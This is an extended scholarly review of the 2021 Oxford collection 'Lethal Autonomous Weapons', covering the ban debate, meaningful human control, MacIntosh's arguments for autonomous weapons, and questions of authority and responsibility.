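# "Lethal Autonomous Weapons" (Oxford University Press, 2021)

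## The book, its authors and the debate it entered

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Re-Examining the Law and Ethics of Robotic Warfare* is a collection of essays on whether weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves can be moral and lawful. Jai Galliott, Duncan MacIntosh and Jens David Ohlin edited it, and Oxford University Press published it in 2021 in its series Ethics, National Security, and the Rule of Law. It has an introduction and seventeen chapters. The month of publication is listed as February in one catalogue and April in another.

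Galliott then directed the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He had resigned a military commission in 2007 to work on the ethics of military robots, as he recalls in his foreword to Umbrello's *Designed for Death*, a later book on the design of autonomous weapons. MacIntosh was a professor of philosophy at Dalhousie University in Canada. He had worked on the rationality of commitments and threats, a subject he returns to throughout his chapter. Ohlin was a professor of international and criminal law at Cornell. He co-edited the Oxford series as well as the book, and had already co-edited volumes on targeted killing and on cyberwar.

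Some of the chapters began as papers for a conference on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, or CERL, held at the University of Pennsylvania on 21 and 22 November 2014. MacIntosh and Ohlin sat on the centre's executive board, and each moderated a session. CERL's *Annual Report 2014-2015* (2015) describes the usual procedure: participants could submit an original paper for discussion at the conference, and the centre then considered it for a volume of essays. (It still works this way. CERL's *Ethical and Legal Frameworks for Weaponized AI and Robotics* announces a conference in October 2026 towards a new volume in the same series.)

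MacIntosh's conference paper, *Firing, Forgetting...* (2014), defended autonomous weapons and also proposed automating the enforcement and even the formulation of law, arguing that robots could apply rules without human bias or weakness of will. His chapter, *Fire and Forget* (2021), addresses the narrower question of when it is right to use an autonomous weapon. Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle's chapter on how people judge robots that kill and M. L. Cummings's chapter on the human role in weapon design have the same titles as the corresponding conference papers. Ohlin's conference paper, on the liability of machines, is at least closely related to his chapter.

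Opponents of the weapons were well represented at the conference. The roboticist Noel Sharkey gave an address on keeping weapons under human control, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch sat on a panel about a ban, and Peter Asaro contributed a paper on robotic weapons and the law. None of the three has a chapter in the book. Sharkey's paper was already due to appear in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection edited by Nehal Bhuta and colleagues and published in 2016.

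### The campaign for a ban and the editors' answer

The public argument had started two years before the conference. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a worldwide ban, and that October the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed to promote one, as Howard recounts in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The British group Article 36 hosted the campaign's launch in London on 23 April 2013. Its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), warned that armed forces already had some weapons that made the final choice of target. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons only. Tens of thousands of people signed its call, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

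Experts first met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014. Governments agreed in April 2018 to continue the talks, as Galliott and Forge note in a published exchange on the ethics of weapons research. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to kill without human involvement politically unacceptable and morally repulsive. When the book appeared in 2021, the talks had produced neither a ban nor an agreed definition of the weapons, and the great powers had largely declined to support a ban.

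The editors titled their introduction "An Effort to Balance the Lopsided Autonomous Weapons Debate". The publisher is blunter in its description of *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, complaining that the public has had "a heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots" in a discussion framed by the Terminator and HAL 9000, and calling for "a willingness to challenge the orthodoxy".

Press coverage was probably lopsided against autonomous weapons. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes newspaper coverage as pejorative and heavy on Terminator pictures, and academic work as more balanced, though with a majority still against the weapons. In *Balancing the lopsided debate*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja say the UN's official expert group gave little attention to the possible benefits of autonomous functions. Neither source is neutral, since the first paper's title calls the bias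 against the weapons unfounded, and Jevglevskaja and Liivoja wrote a chapter of the book. Their accounts are still plausible, but they concern what people wrote and said. Campaigners had won very little from governments, and someone who looked only at what states had agreed to might have thought the debate favoured the weapons.

Galliott also objected to the campaign on practical grounds. In his foreword to Umbrello's book, he predicts that only states that never meant to build such weapons would join a blanket treaty, while the major powers would go on building them without any rules. He prefers a middle path in which people direct the technology towards ends they can control.

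### The terms of the argument

Both sides most often quote the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. A munition that circles over a battlefield until its sensors pick up an enemy radar, and then dives on it, qualifies because nobody, including whoever launched it, chose that radar. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because its crew decides whom to strike and when.

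In 2014 CERL asked the participants whether a definition should depend on what a weapon can do or on how its operator uses it, a difficulty for any definition. A missile battery that can pick its own targets, but that its crew has set to require approval for each one, is autonomous by the first test but not by the second. Human Rights Watch instead makes the lack of human control part of its definition, so its proposed ban does not cover weapons under adequate control. As a result, people who disagree about "autonomous weapons" sometimes have different machines in mind.

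Much of the argument is about the human's place in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person is in the loop if the weapon needs approval for each attack, as an armed drone does. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks unless someone stops it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can override it. A person is out of the loop if they can neither approve nor veto an attack, as with the circling munition if it has no radio link. MacIntosh adds that being out of the loop comes in degrees. A commander may decide that someone has to die and leave a machine only to carry out that decision, or may also let the machine decide whether anyone has to die.

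MacIntosh applies the phrase "fire and forget" to autonomous weapons in general. But The Forge, a website of the Australian defence department, lists fire-and-forget munitions as an example of human-in-the-loop weapons, since they do their limited targeting only after a person has approved it.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how the parties to a war fight. Three of its rules recur throughout the book and can be illustrated by an ammunition truck standing beside a busy market. Distinction allows an attacker to aim at the truck but not at the shoppers. Necessity requires the attack to serve a military purpose, which it would not if the enemy had emptied and abandoned the truck. Proportionality forbids attacking even a full truck if the expected harm to the shoppers would be excessive compared with the military gain. MacIntosh calls the first rule "distinctness"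 and describes it as targeting combatants before civilians, but the law never permits attacks directed at civilians. International humanitarian law also obliges states to examine whether a new weapon could comply with the rules. This duty comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group Article 36 is named.

Philosophers call such rules *jus in bello*, the principles of just conduct in war. *Jus ad bellum* covers when it is just to go to war. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, lists its usual conditions: just cause, right intention, proper authority, last resort, a probability of success, and proportionality. A state can satisfy one set of principles and violate the other. A state that invades its neighbour for oil fights an unjust war even if its soldiers never harm a civilian, and the neighbour can defend itself justly and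 still commit war crimes. Both sets include proportionality, but in *jus ad bellum* it weighs the harm of the whole war against the good the war would do. Phillips observes that most writing on autonomous weapons concerns conduct in war. A machine on guard in peacetime that opens fire by itself also raises a question of *jus ad bellum*, because it may have started a war, which only a state has the authority to do.

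"Meaningful human control" is the requirement that people keep real control over the use of force. The phrase entered the debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy which argued that international law should positively require such control over individual attacks. People soon dropped the reference to individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether they meant control over the weapon system as a whole, its critical functions, or each attack. An officer who tests a weapon thoroughly, sets its limits and sends it out for a day might have meaningful control over the system but not over each attack.

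The word "meaningful" is no clearer. If an operator has three seconds to accept each target that a computer proposes and no means of checking any of them, there is a human in the loop, but hardly anyone would call the control meaningful. This vagueness helped the phrase spread, but it also lets critics object that supporters of the requirement have not said what they want.

The last term is the responsibility gap, the alleged situation in which a weapon does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the argument its best-known form. Suppose an artificially intelligent weapon deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argues that none of the three candidates for blame is suitable. The programmers could not have foreseen what a system that learns and chooses for itself would do. The commander who sent it out did not control its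 choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths, and he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. His argument depends on how independent the machine is, because if its behaviour is predictable enough, the people who built it or sent it can be blamed. Galliott calls Sparrow's choice between blaming a robot and blaming a human unfairly a false dichotomy, and several of the book's authors try to close the gap or to show that it does not exist.

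### The seventeen chapters

The publisher's catalogue divides the chapters into four parts. The longer titles appear here in shortened form.

| Part | Chapter | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons | 1. Fire and Forget | Duncan MacIntosh |
| | 2. The Robot Dogs of War | Deane-Peter Baker |
| | 3. Understanding AI and Autonomy | Tim McFarland, Jai Galliott |
| | 4. The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons | Jason Scholz, Jai Galliott |
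| Humans, Robots and Values | 5. Programming Precision? | Steven J. Barela, Avery Plaw |
| | 6. May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives? | Matthias Scheutz, Bertram F. Malle |
| | 7. The Better Instincts of Humanity | Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja |
| | 8. Toward a Positive Statement of Ethical Principles for Military AI | Jai Galliott |
| | 9. Empirical Data on Attitudes | Jai Galliott, Bianca Baggiarini, Sean Rupka |
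| The Rationality of Automaticity | 10. The Automation of Authority | Donovan Phillips |
| | 11. Autonomous Weapons and the Future of Armed Conflict | Alex Leveringhaus |
| | 12. Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes | Jens David Ohlin |
| | 13. Blind Brains and Moral Machines | Nicholas G. Evans |
| Developing Meaningful Human Control | 14. Enforced Transparency | Armin Krishnan |
| | 15. Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems | Kate Devitt |
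| | 16. Proposing a Regional Normative Framework | Austin Wyatt, Jai Galliott |
| | 17. The Human Role in Autonomous Weapon Design and Deployment | M. L. Cummings |

Two part titles come almost unchanged from sessions of the 2014 conference, "The Rationality and Morality of Automaticity" and "On the Concept of Meaningful Human Control". Galliott wrote or co-wrote five of the seventeen chapters, with at least one in every part except the third, so his views shape the book more than any other contributor's.

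The catalogue lists a part called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons" but no part named for the case against them. "Balance" here means adding arguments to the less represented side of a wider debate. That is a reasonable aim for editors, but it makes the book a poor choice as anyone's only reading on the subject. The contributors do not all take the same side, however. Phillips doubts that machines that begin hostilities by themselves can meet the condition of proper authority, and Krishnan's full title likens autonomous weapons to biological ones, as weapons that people may be unable to control.

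## Whether a human must take the final decision to kill

### The case for a human decision

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) that a human being must take the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". The law forbids killing except where it is necessary, and even a soldier with a legal right to shoot has to judge whether to do so. O'Connell thinks this judgement requires a conscience and must be made by someone whom others can hold to account. She expects that computers may learn to do what battlefield lawyers do now, but she would refuse the decision even to a computer that replicated human conscience, because nobody could hold it accountable.

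Some defenders of the weapons reply that people are always involved because people write the programs. O'Connell argues that writing a program months or years before an attack is not meaningful involvement. She would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. But she accepts that her rule might require states to refit their intercontinental missiles, which nobody can call back after launch.

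The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wants a human to decide on each use of force. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, adds that the person deciding needs time, training and information, so someone who merely approves a stream of targets on a screen does not count. He compares killing with judging in court, where the right to due process lets a defendant question the rules, and whether they fit the case, before people who can understand the answer. Asaro concludes that no level of accuracy would justify replacing the judge with a program, and he applies the same principle to weapons. MacIntosh reports that, in a later chapter, Asaro argues that the public expects meaningful human control and that the law should respect public morality even before anyone has written it down. He also suspects that the dignity of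 the person who dies requires a human killer.

### MacIntosh's reply

MacIntosh thinks neither author has argued for these claims in depth. He offers a choice between a bad human who would kill someone who does not deserve it and a good robot that would kill only someone who does. He says we would pick the robot and concludes that human control cannot be what matters. He instead proposes "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

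The example shows that human control is not enough to make a killing right, and that it can be worth giving up to prevent a wrongful death, but not that human control has no value. Asaro could also answer that a machine that convicted only the guilty would still deny defendants a hearing. But MacIntosh would automate the law as well, as his conference paper showed. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), he argues that the rule of law itself requires this as far as possible. He and Asaro disagree about whether justice requires anything beyond a correct result, and their disagreement about weapons is one instance of this.

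MacIntosh then asks three questions about a weapon that has followed its program and is about to kill: should anyone revisit the decision, should they reverse it, and should a human or the weapon itself do the reconsidering? O'Connell's rule implies that someone should always revisit the decision and that this must be a human. MacIntosh rejects both claims.

MacIntosh assumes throughout that the user is rational, has morally good aims, and chooses whichever action has the highest moral expected utility. An action's moral expected utility is the sum of the moral values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the penultimate draft of his chapter, which is openly available, he lists thirteen kinds of case in which such a person could rightly use an autonomous weapon, usually without stepping in afterwards. The cases fall into four groups.

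| Reason for keeping people out | MacIntosh's cases |
|---|---|
| Reconsidering would spoil a plan or a threat | Plans made with a clearer head; immediate horror for long-term good; keeping to a strategy; doomsday machines; threats too terrible to carry out |
| Nobody can recall the weapon, or a recall link would be dangerous | Unrecallable weapons |
| The killing would harm the person who does it, or would be worse for being deliberate | Protecting the killer's moral character; spreading responsibility, as in a firing squad; striking at random when all the targets are morally equal |
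| A machine would do better, or there are too few people | Training robots in battle; precision; speed; guarding remote sites |

In MacIntosh's planning cases, a commander may see what ought to be done more clearly before a battle than during it, and should then keep to her plan. MacIntosh thinks the commander has a new reason to call off the attack if she learns that far more people will die than she expected, but not if she feels pity that she knew from the start would tempt her to stop.

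He also considers an objection based on the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The objection is that people may discover, in the act of killing, that any death is more horrible than they had thought, and that automation would remove this chance to learn. MacIntosh replies that people can learn it afterwards, from witnesses and film. He adds that the mere possibility of a moral discovery cannot be a reason to wait, since every decision carries that possibility. This is a good answer to the concern about what the killer learns, but someone who learns it afterwards can no longer spare the person killed.

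A radio link lets an operator recall a weapon and abort a strike, but the enemy could hack it. An invented example, not MacIntosh's, shows how to weigh this benefit against the risk. Without a link, a strike has a 0.9 chance of going well, worth +100, and a 0.1 chance of hitting the wrong people, worth −200, so its expected value is 90 − 20 = 70. With a link, an operator can abort half of the strikes that would hit the wrong people. An aborted strike is worth 0, so the expected value rises to 90 − 10 = 80. But if an enemy hijacks the weapon, the outcome is worth −1,000. If the chance of a hijacking is *h*, the expected value with a link is 80(1 − *h*) − 1,000*h*, or 80 − 1,080*h*, which is more than 70 only if *h* is below about 0.9%.

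The answer changes easily. If the weapon went wrong in one strike out of a hundred, the link would be worth having only if the chance of a hijacking were below about 0.1%. Even an unhackable link would do more harm than good if the operator, from fear or confusion, called off more than one in nine of the good strikes. So the argument depends on facts about particular weapons and their operators, and MacIntosh gives no figures for either.

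In the cases about conscience, some people must die to save many others. Killing them might traumatise a soldier, or coarsen her so that she does evil more easily later. MacIntosh would rather leave the killing to a machine, which would not suffer from it. He observes that armies already spread the burden of killing when a commander gives a general order and a subordinate decides whom to shoot and when.

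Heller (2023), who also defends the weapons, argues almost the opposite in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller answers the complaint that machines cannot suffer for killing by noting that the person who activates them may well suffer. MacIntosh and Heller may both be partly right, since that person might suffer less than someone who kills at close range. But Heller's answer becomes weaker the better a weapon protects its user's conscience. MacIntosh worries about users too squeamish to do what they ought to, but reluctance to kill also saves people who need not die.

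Precision and speed are the most obvious reasons to let a weapon fire without human approval. In one of MacIntosh's examples, an automatic gun on an aircraft carrier can fire at anything that approaches fast and does not identify itself as civilian, because such a craft would have no legitimate reason to be there. If the gun had to wait for approval each time, it might fire too late. His other example of precision is much weaker. He imagines a weapon that uses metal detectors to pick out people carrying arms, and he treats those people as threats, but they could be shepherds or policemen.

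### How far the reply reaches

Precision and speed matter more to the argument than their place near the end of the list suggests. Many of the other cases, including those about plans and recall links, support leaving a weapon alone after launch, but not letting it choose whom to attack. A commander who picks out a building and fires a missile that can't be recalled has kept to her plan and avoided the risk of hacking, while still choosing the target herself.

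To justify that, MacIntosh needs a machine that can tell targets apart at least as well as a person could in the time available. In his companion article, he concedes that recognising things in one's surroundings is among the hardest skills to automate. He means to show that moral and legal reasoning is easy by comparison, but a weapon has to recognise people before it can apply any rule to them.

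MacIntosh also assumes a conscientious and well-informed commander, while O'Connell wants a treaty, which would bind careless and cruel governments too. He shows that such a commander would sometimes do better without a final human decision. This refutes the claim that a human decision is always best, and he states his conclusion in roughly those terms. But a lawmaker would also need to know how often the exceptions arise and whether governments would keep to them, which MacIntosh does not establish. Without that, the exceptions are a poor argument against a treaty, just as it is a poor argument against speed limits that a skilled driver may do no harm at high speed on an empty road.

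### Dignity and landmines

Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, urge campaigners to put human dignity ahead of the risk to civilians as the main argument for a ban. The dignity argument has the advantage that better sensors would not weaken it, because it treats death by machine as wrong in itself.

MacIntosh doubts that letting a machine take the final decision to kill is wrong in itself. Even if it were, he argues, it might still be the lesser evil, just as a person should grab a hot doorknob to escape a fire even though pain is bad. He imagines a village about to fall to ISIL, whose only defence is an automatic sentry gun, and thinks anyone would switch it on. He also imagines a captive who can choose between a quick death by machine and a slow beheading. Death by machine might even be easier to face because, as in a natural disaster, there is no contempt and nobody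 to plead with. He admits that a human is preferable in some other cases, and that he might prefer a gentle death at the hands of a loving spouse to one by euthanasia machine.

The village is MacIntosh's best example, because most people in that case would let some other concern outweigh dignity. The example of the captive is weaker, because the captive chooses how he dies and an enemy soldier in an autonomous weapon's path does not. MacIntosh also asks why anyone who would gladly take water from a supply drone in the desert should mind being killed by a machine. But people demand a justification for a killing, which they do not usually do for a gift.

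MacIntosh thinks other people's dignity counts too. A killer's victims may be owed his death, and decent people should not have to demean themselves by killing him. People who commit monstrous acts may also forfeit any right to a dignified death. This last point might apply to a terrorist but hardly to an ordinary conscript. MacIntosh does accept that we may have a duty to respect an enemy's ideas of dignity, even mistaken ones, and that this duty could rule out killing by robot.

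Landmines are the standard counterexample to MacIntosh's view because they are notorious for killing without a human decision. He answers that the fault lies in leaving them active after the war, when they would predictably need to be switched off. He would accept mines that only the enemy was likely to walk into, provided that they became harmless over time or their owners could deactivate and collect them. He thinks a weapon that strikes after seconds differs only in degree from one that strikes after years.

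O'Connell's whole argument is that this difference in time matters, and MacIntosh's own method partly supports her. The longer the delay before a weapon goes off, the less its user knows about who will be there, and the lower its expected moral utility is likely to be. On his premises, her time limit is therefore a useful rule of thumb but not an absolute rule.

### Control before the attack

Several other chapters also question the demand for control. McFarland and Galliott doubt that meaningful human control can support a case against killer robots at all. In a separate book, which Heller quotes, McFarland argues that an autonomous weapon does what its program determines, even when nobody foresaw the result, and so remains "just an instrument of the will of its developers" and users. On this view, people have not handed over any decision, because the machine does not make one. This is a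 useful correction to talk of robots with minds of their own. But people who ask for control worry about not knowing what a weapon will do next, and that can happen even when the weapon is entirely someone's instrument.

Baker's "The Robot Dogs of War" compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries (the "dogs of war") and with the dogs that special forces use. People question whether each is reliable, controllable, accountable and properly motivated. Baker argues that these doubts either fail or depend on circumstances, so they do not make it wrong in principle to use any of the three. An army that releases a dog does not dictate each bite, but it manages the risk through training and limits on when handlers may release the dog. Baker's conclusion depends partly on whether the same methods would work for software.

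Devitt's chapter uses epistemology, the study of knowledge, to work out what people and machines need to know before an attack, without arguing for or against the weapons. Her proposal combines Bayesian reasoning, in which people adjust how strongly they believe something as evidence arrives, with the idea that knowing something means getting it right through competence and not by luck. Suppose a weapon attacks a delivery van that it has mistaken for an ammunition truck, and the enemy happens to have hidden ammunition in that van. The right thing has happened, which is all that MacIntosh's "moral control" literally requires, but nobody should trust the weapon to identify its next target, because it was right only by luck.

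Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, points out that even an attentive person takes about half a second to press a button, which can be too long when a mortar shell is incoming. In a separate 2019 article, she proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". As Heller describes it, people would first choose a lawful target or class of targets, then make sure the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. Trabucco, writing in *International Law Studies*, likewise looks for human decisions throughout a weapon's life, from its design to its use in battle.

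Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, accepts the requirement of human control but argues that people can meet it in advance. He calls the stricter requirement, a human in each individual attack, a ban in disguise that would rule out even the anti-missile systems almost nobody objects to. His example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users decide beforehand what it can hit, without watching the attack, if they keep it away from farmland and building sites, send it out at night, limit its range and set it to switch itself off after an hour.

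Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", because it carries out what its user has already decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, in which a computer recommends targets and a person approves them out of deference. A will-offloading system can involve less human control than a will-extending one, even though it has a human in the loop. This is Wood's most valuable point, because it shows that human control doesn't depend on a person being present at the final step. He also differs here from MacIntosh, who would accept a sufficiently good machine deciding on its own whether someone has to die.

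Wood's argument has two difficulties. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. If so, a person can have control in his sense and still behave appallingly, and nearly all the moral limits must come from the rules on whom one may attack. He also assumes that users act in good faith, because no rules would matter to people who did not. But most rules are for people who mean to comply and cut corners when they are in a hurry.

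### Real soldiers and ideal machines

Heller goes further and argues that human control during an attack would make things worse. Supporters of such control usually ask for an operator who understands the whole situation, has time to deliberate and can call off the attack. Heller replies that psychologists have shown that people under pressure rarely meet this standard. In one study, trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and remembered the evidence that favoured their own conclusion. The experienced officers did no better than the novices.

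People make further errors when they work with machines. Operators tend to trust a computer too much, and warning them about this can make them trust it too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding data from their own combat system, which showed that the plane was climbing. Heller expects faster weapons and swarms to make supervision impossible anyway. He prefers Cummings's certification, because those who program and activate a weapon decide in "the cooler moments before combat begins". MacIntosh's companion article makes the same point about programmers, who can work at leisure while others check for bias. But calm people can share a false assumption too, and every copy of the weapon will then act on it.

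Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, agree with Heller that soldiers are flawed and that human supervision does not solve every problem. But they object that he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence for the machine comes from companies with a commercial interest. One figure, of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

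Even if such a figure held in a war, it could mislead. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, and 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 have guns. It will flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 50 people who have none, so roughly five of every six people it flags will be unarmed. Better software would reduce the errors, but a test in a mall cannot show how many would remain in a ruined city where an enemy is trying to fool the sensors.

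Schwarz and Renic also cite a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American system that proposes targets for people to approve, can sign off as many as 80 in an hour. They present this as evidence of what autonomous targeting is really like. It is equally good evidence for Heller, since those operators have the formal power to say no but very little time to use it.

Part of the dispute cannot be settled by evidence. Schwarz and Renic argue that even a soldier firing at an unseen enemy understands what it means to kill, and that the law of war was written for flawed people who have this understanding. Heller replies that such objections would forbid autonomous weapons even if they saved civilians. The rest of the dispute is about how well the weapons perform. Certification could help settle it only if the testers could reproduce real battle conditions and were independent enough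 to fail a weapon their own government wanted.

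## Responsibility, authority and blame

Certification might show that a weapon hits the right targets, but it would not settle who had gone to war if the weapon fired first in peacetime, or who should be held responsible for the deaths if it still went wrong.

### Who starts the war

Before Phillips turns to the authority to start a war, he rejects an objection about proportionality. Heather Roff argued in 2015 that even a state defending itself cannot wage a proportionate war if it plans to use autonomous weapons. She relies on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that every foreseeable harm counts against going to war but only benefits connected with the just cause count in its favour. On his view, for example, a government must count an expected economic slump among the harms of a war but may not count an expected boom among the benefits.

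In Roff's example, an aggressor attacks a state that has put autonomous weapons in its front line. At first the aggressor destroys only machines, and the defender may not kill people over damaged property. Phillips replies that the defender is protecting its territory, not its machines. He is right, because an army that crosses a border has invaded the state even if it damages only a fence.

Roff's better argument is about the later effects of using autonomous weapons. She expects people who lack them to hate those who use them, which would make peace harder to reach, and she thinks American drone strikes have already helped terrorist groups recruit. She also expects other states to arm themselves in response, and wars to become more common as they become easier to fight. Phillips answers that every advantage in war, including larger numbers and better ground, causes resentment, and that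 a state with a just cause need not appease the wrongdoer. But an insurgency's new recruits may have been bystanders until the strikes began, and a state that keeps making enemies may fail to achieve even a just aim.

Phillips thinks an arms race would do little harm, because states should fight only as a last resort and because the states able to build the weapons are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. This is the weakest part of his chapter. China is spending heavily on drone swarms, and Russia has reportedly used weapons with fully autonomous functions in Ukraine. Democratic oversight can also fail. Two stable democracies led the Iraq War, which Phillips himself doubts a competent machine would have started. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, warns that automation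 can make it less likely that anyone in an armed force will answer for harm, which would weaken the oversight Phillips relies on.

Phillips's own objection applies even if the weapons work perfectly. It concerns campaigns against armed groups, in which states increasingly hunt particular people, sometimes far from any battlefield. American forces in Afghanistan collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million people between 2004 and 2011, equivalent to about one in six men of fighting age. Only computers can sift so much information, and Phillips asks what would happen if they also acted on it.

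He imagines a state at peace that has set up a system to detect and respond to threats. The system finds good evidence of an imminent attack and calculates that diplomacy cannot prevent it. It sends out its weapons, which kill or capture only people who are liable to attack and keep civilian casualties to a minimum. The human members of the armed forces learn of the operation too late to change it. The threat is real, and everything goes as well as it could.

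Phillips then asks, "Who went to war here?" The government did not decide on the operation or even know about it. He adds that it is unclear whether such fighting counts as an armed conflict, and so whether the law of war protects the people caught up in it.

An obvious reply is that the state authorised the system in advance. International law already holds states responsible for what their organs do, even when those organs exceed their instructions. Phillips answers that people who, like MacIntosh, want machines to enforce the law impartially cannot make this reply, because such machines would fight for justice and not to carry out a state's political will. But this objection does not apply to a government that authorises a weapon for ordinary national defence.

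Phillips takes a better answer from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, who holds that both the people in whose name a state fights and the people it means to help must be able to veto the war. The American government fought the Gulf War in the name of Americans and partly for the benefit of Kuwaitis. If the Kuwaitis had objected, that would have been good evidence that the war was unjust, because they were better placed to judge what liberation was worth to them. In Phillips's example, nobody can veto the operation because nobody hears about it in time.

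Benbaji's vetoes are useful mainly because they make it more likely that a war is just, so someone could reply that a sufficiently reliable machine makes them unnecessary. Phillips considers dropping the requirement of proper authority, as the philosopher Cécile Fabre had already proposed for other reasons. He leaves the question open, and adds that regulating such weapons need not mean banning them.

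The argument also applies to some human forces. Border troops with standing orders to return fire may begin a war before any parliament can meet. People tolerate this because the orders are narrow, so society knows in advance what it has agreed to. An order to shoot down missiles that cross a certain line is just as narrow when a machine carries it out, but an order to deal with threats as they arise hands over nearly the whole decision to go to war. Phillips's objection is therefore strong only against weapons with a broad mandate. It does not apply to a weapon used in a war the state has already chosen to fight, such as the munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar.

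### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered, during a war that people have already started. His argument that nobody is to blame relies on the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) find this principle in both moral philosophy and criminal law. For example, a driver who looks after her car is not to blame if a wheel comes off without warning. Sparrow compares the weapon's commander to a parent whose children have left home, but parents do not send their grown children to kill. A commander who launches a weapon because it is lethal, and who knows its choices are hard to predict, has at least chosen to take that risk.

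Ohlin has argued that commanders can be guilty of war crimes they commit through an autonomous weapon, whether or not the machine counts as an agent. He bases this on the Nuremberg trials and later ones, where the machine was metaphorical, such as a concentration camp, and judges had to decide how a defendant could be responsible for letting it commit crimes.

This differs from the better-known doctrine of command responsibility. As the Lieber Institute's *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility* explains, commanders are guilty under that doctrine if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. The doctrine presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine without a guilty mind may be unable to commit one. Ohlin avoids the problem by treating the crime as the commander's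 own.

Ohlin concedes that recklessness poses a serious difficulty. Few commanders would launch a weapon in order to kill prisoners, but more might launch one knowing that it could and hoping that it would not. He thinks international criminal law has never found a coherent way to prosecute such recklessness. If he is right, part of the responsibility gap is real, but it is a gap in the law that states could close by agreeing on how to punish reckless commanders. Sparrow made the stronger claim that nobody would deserve the punishment.

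A conviction might still leave the dead soldiers' families without an explanation. Kneer and Christen point out that philosophers now distinguish the problem of finding someone to blame from that of tracing how a complex system reached its result. A court could convict a reckless commander even if no engineer could explain why the weapon classified surrendering men as a target.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more confidently that AI only continues a long trend, from artillery to strategic bombing, of putting distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that this does not change the morality of war. But Sparrow's example raises a different difficulty from distance, since a gunner thirty kilometres away still knows what he has aimed at.

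Ohlin's chapter, *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes*, is about how people will feel towards the weapons. He starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who coined the term "reactive attitudes" for the resentment, gratitude and similar responses people have to the goodwill or ill will that others show. You resent someone who steps on your hand out of spite, but not someone who does it by accident, even though it hurts just as much. People also feel much less resentment when they take a detached view of someone, as a nurse might of a delirious patient who hits out.

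Ohlin doubts that people will be able to keep to the detached view of autonomous weapons, although it seems to be the right one because the weapons bear nobody ill will. He has argued that a soldier who faces a sophisticated weapon must treat it as if it had beliefs and aims to predict what it will do next, as chess players do with a computer. As the weapons' behaviour becomes more complex, soldiers and civilians may come to resent them as they would resent a person, even though the machines are deterministic.

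Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons would kill fewer civilians in wars against insurgents. Ohlin replies that local people might resent them just as much. Some resentment is inevitable whenever an army uses lethal force, and he thinks autonomous weapons are an unreliable way to reduce it. This gives Roff some support against Phillips, since even a very precise weapon might still drive people to join the enemy. MacIntosh suggests that death by machine might be easier to face because a machine feels no contempt, but if Ohlin is right, people may see contempt in the killing anyway.

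### Whom ordinary people blame

Kneer and Christen discuss a worry raised by the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that people want to punish somebody for a wrongful death even when nobody deserves it. They might blame an engineer who took every precaution. They might also blame the machine and excuse a negligent commander, and manufacturers would have a reason to encourage this.

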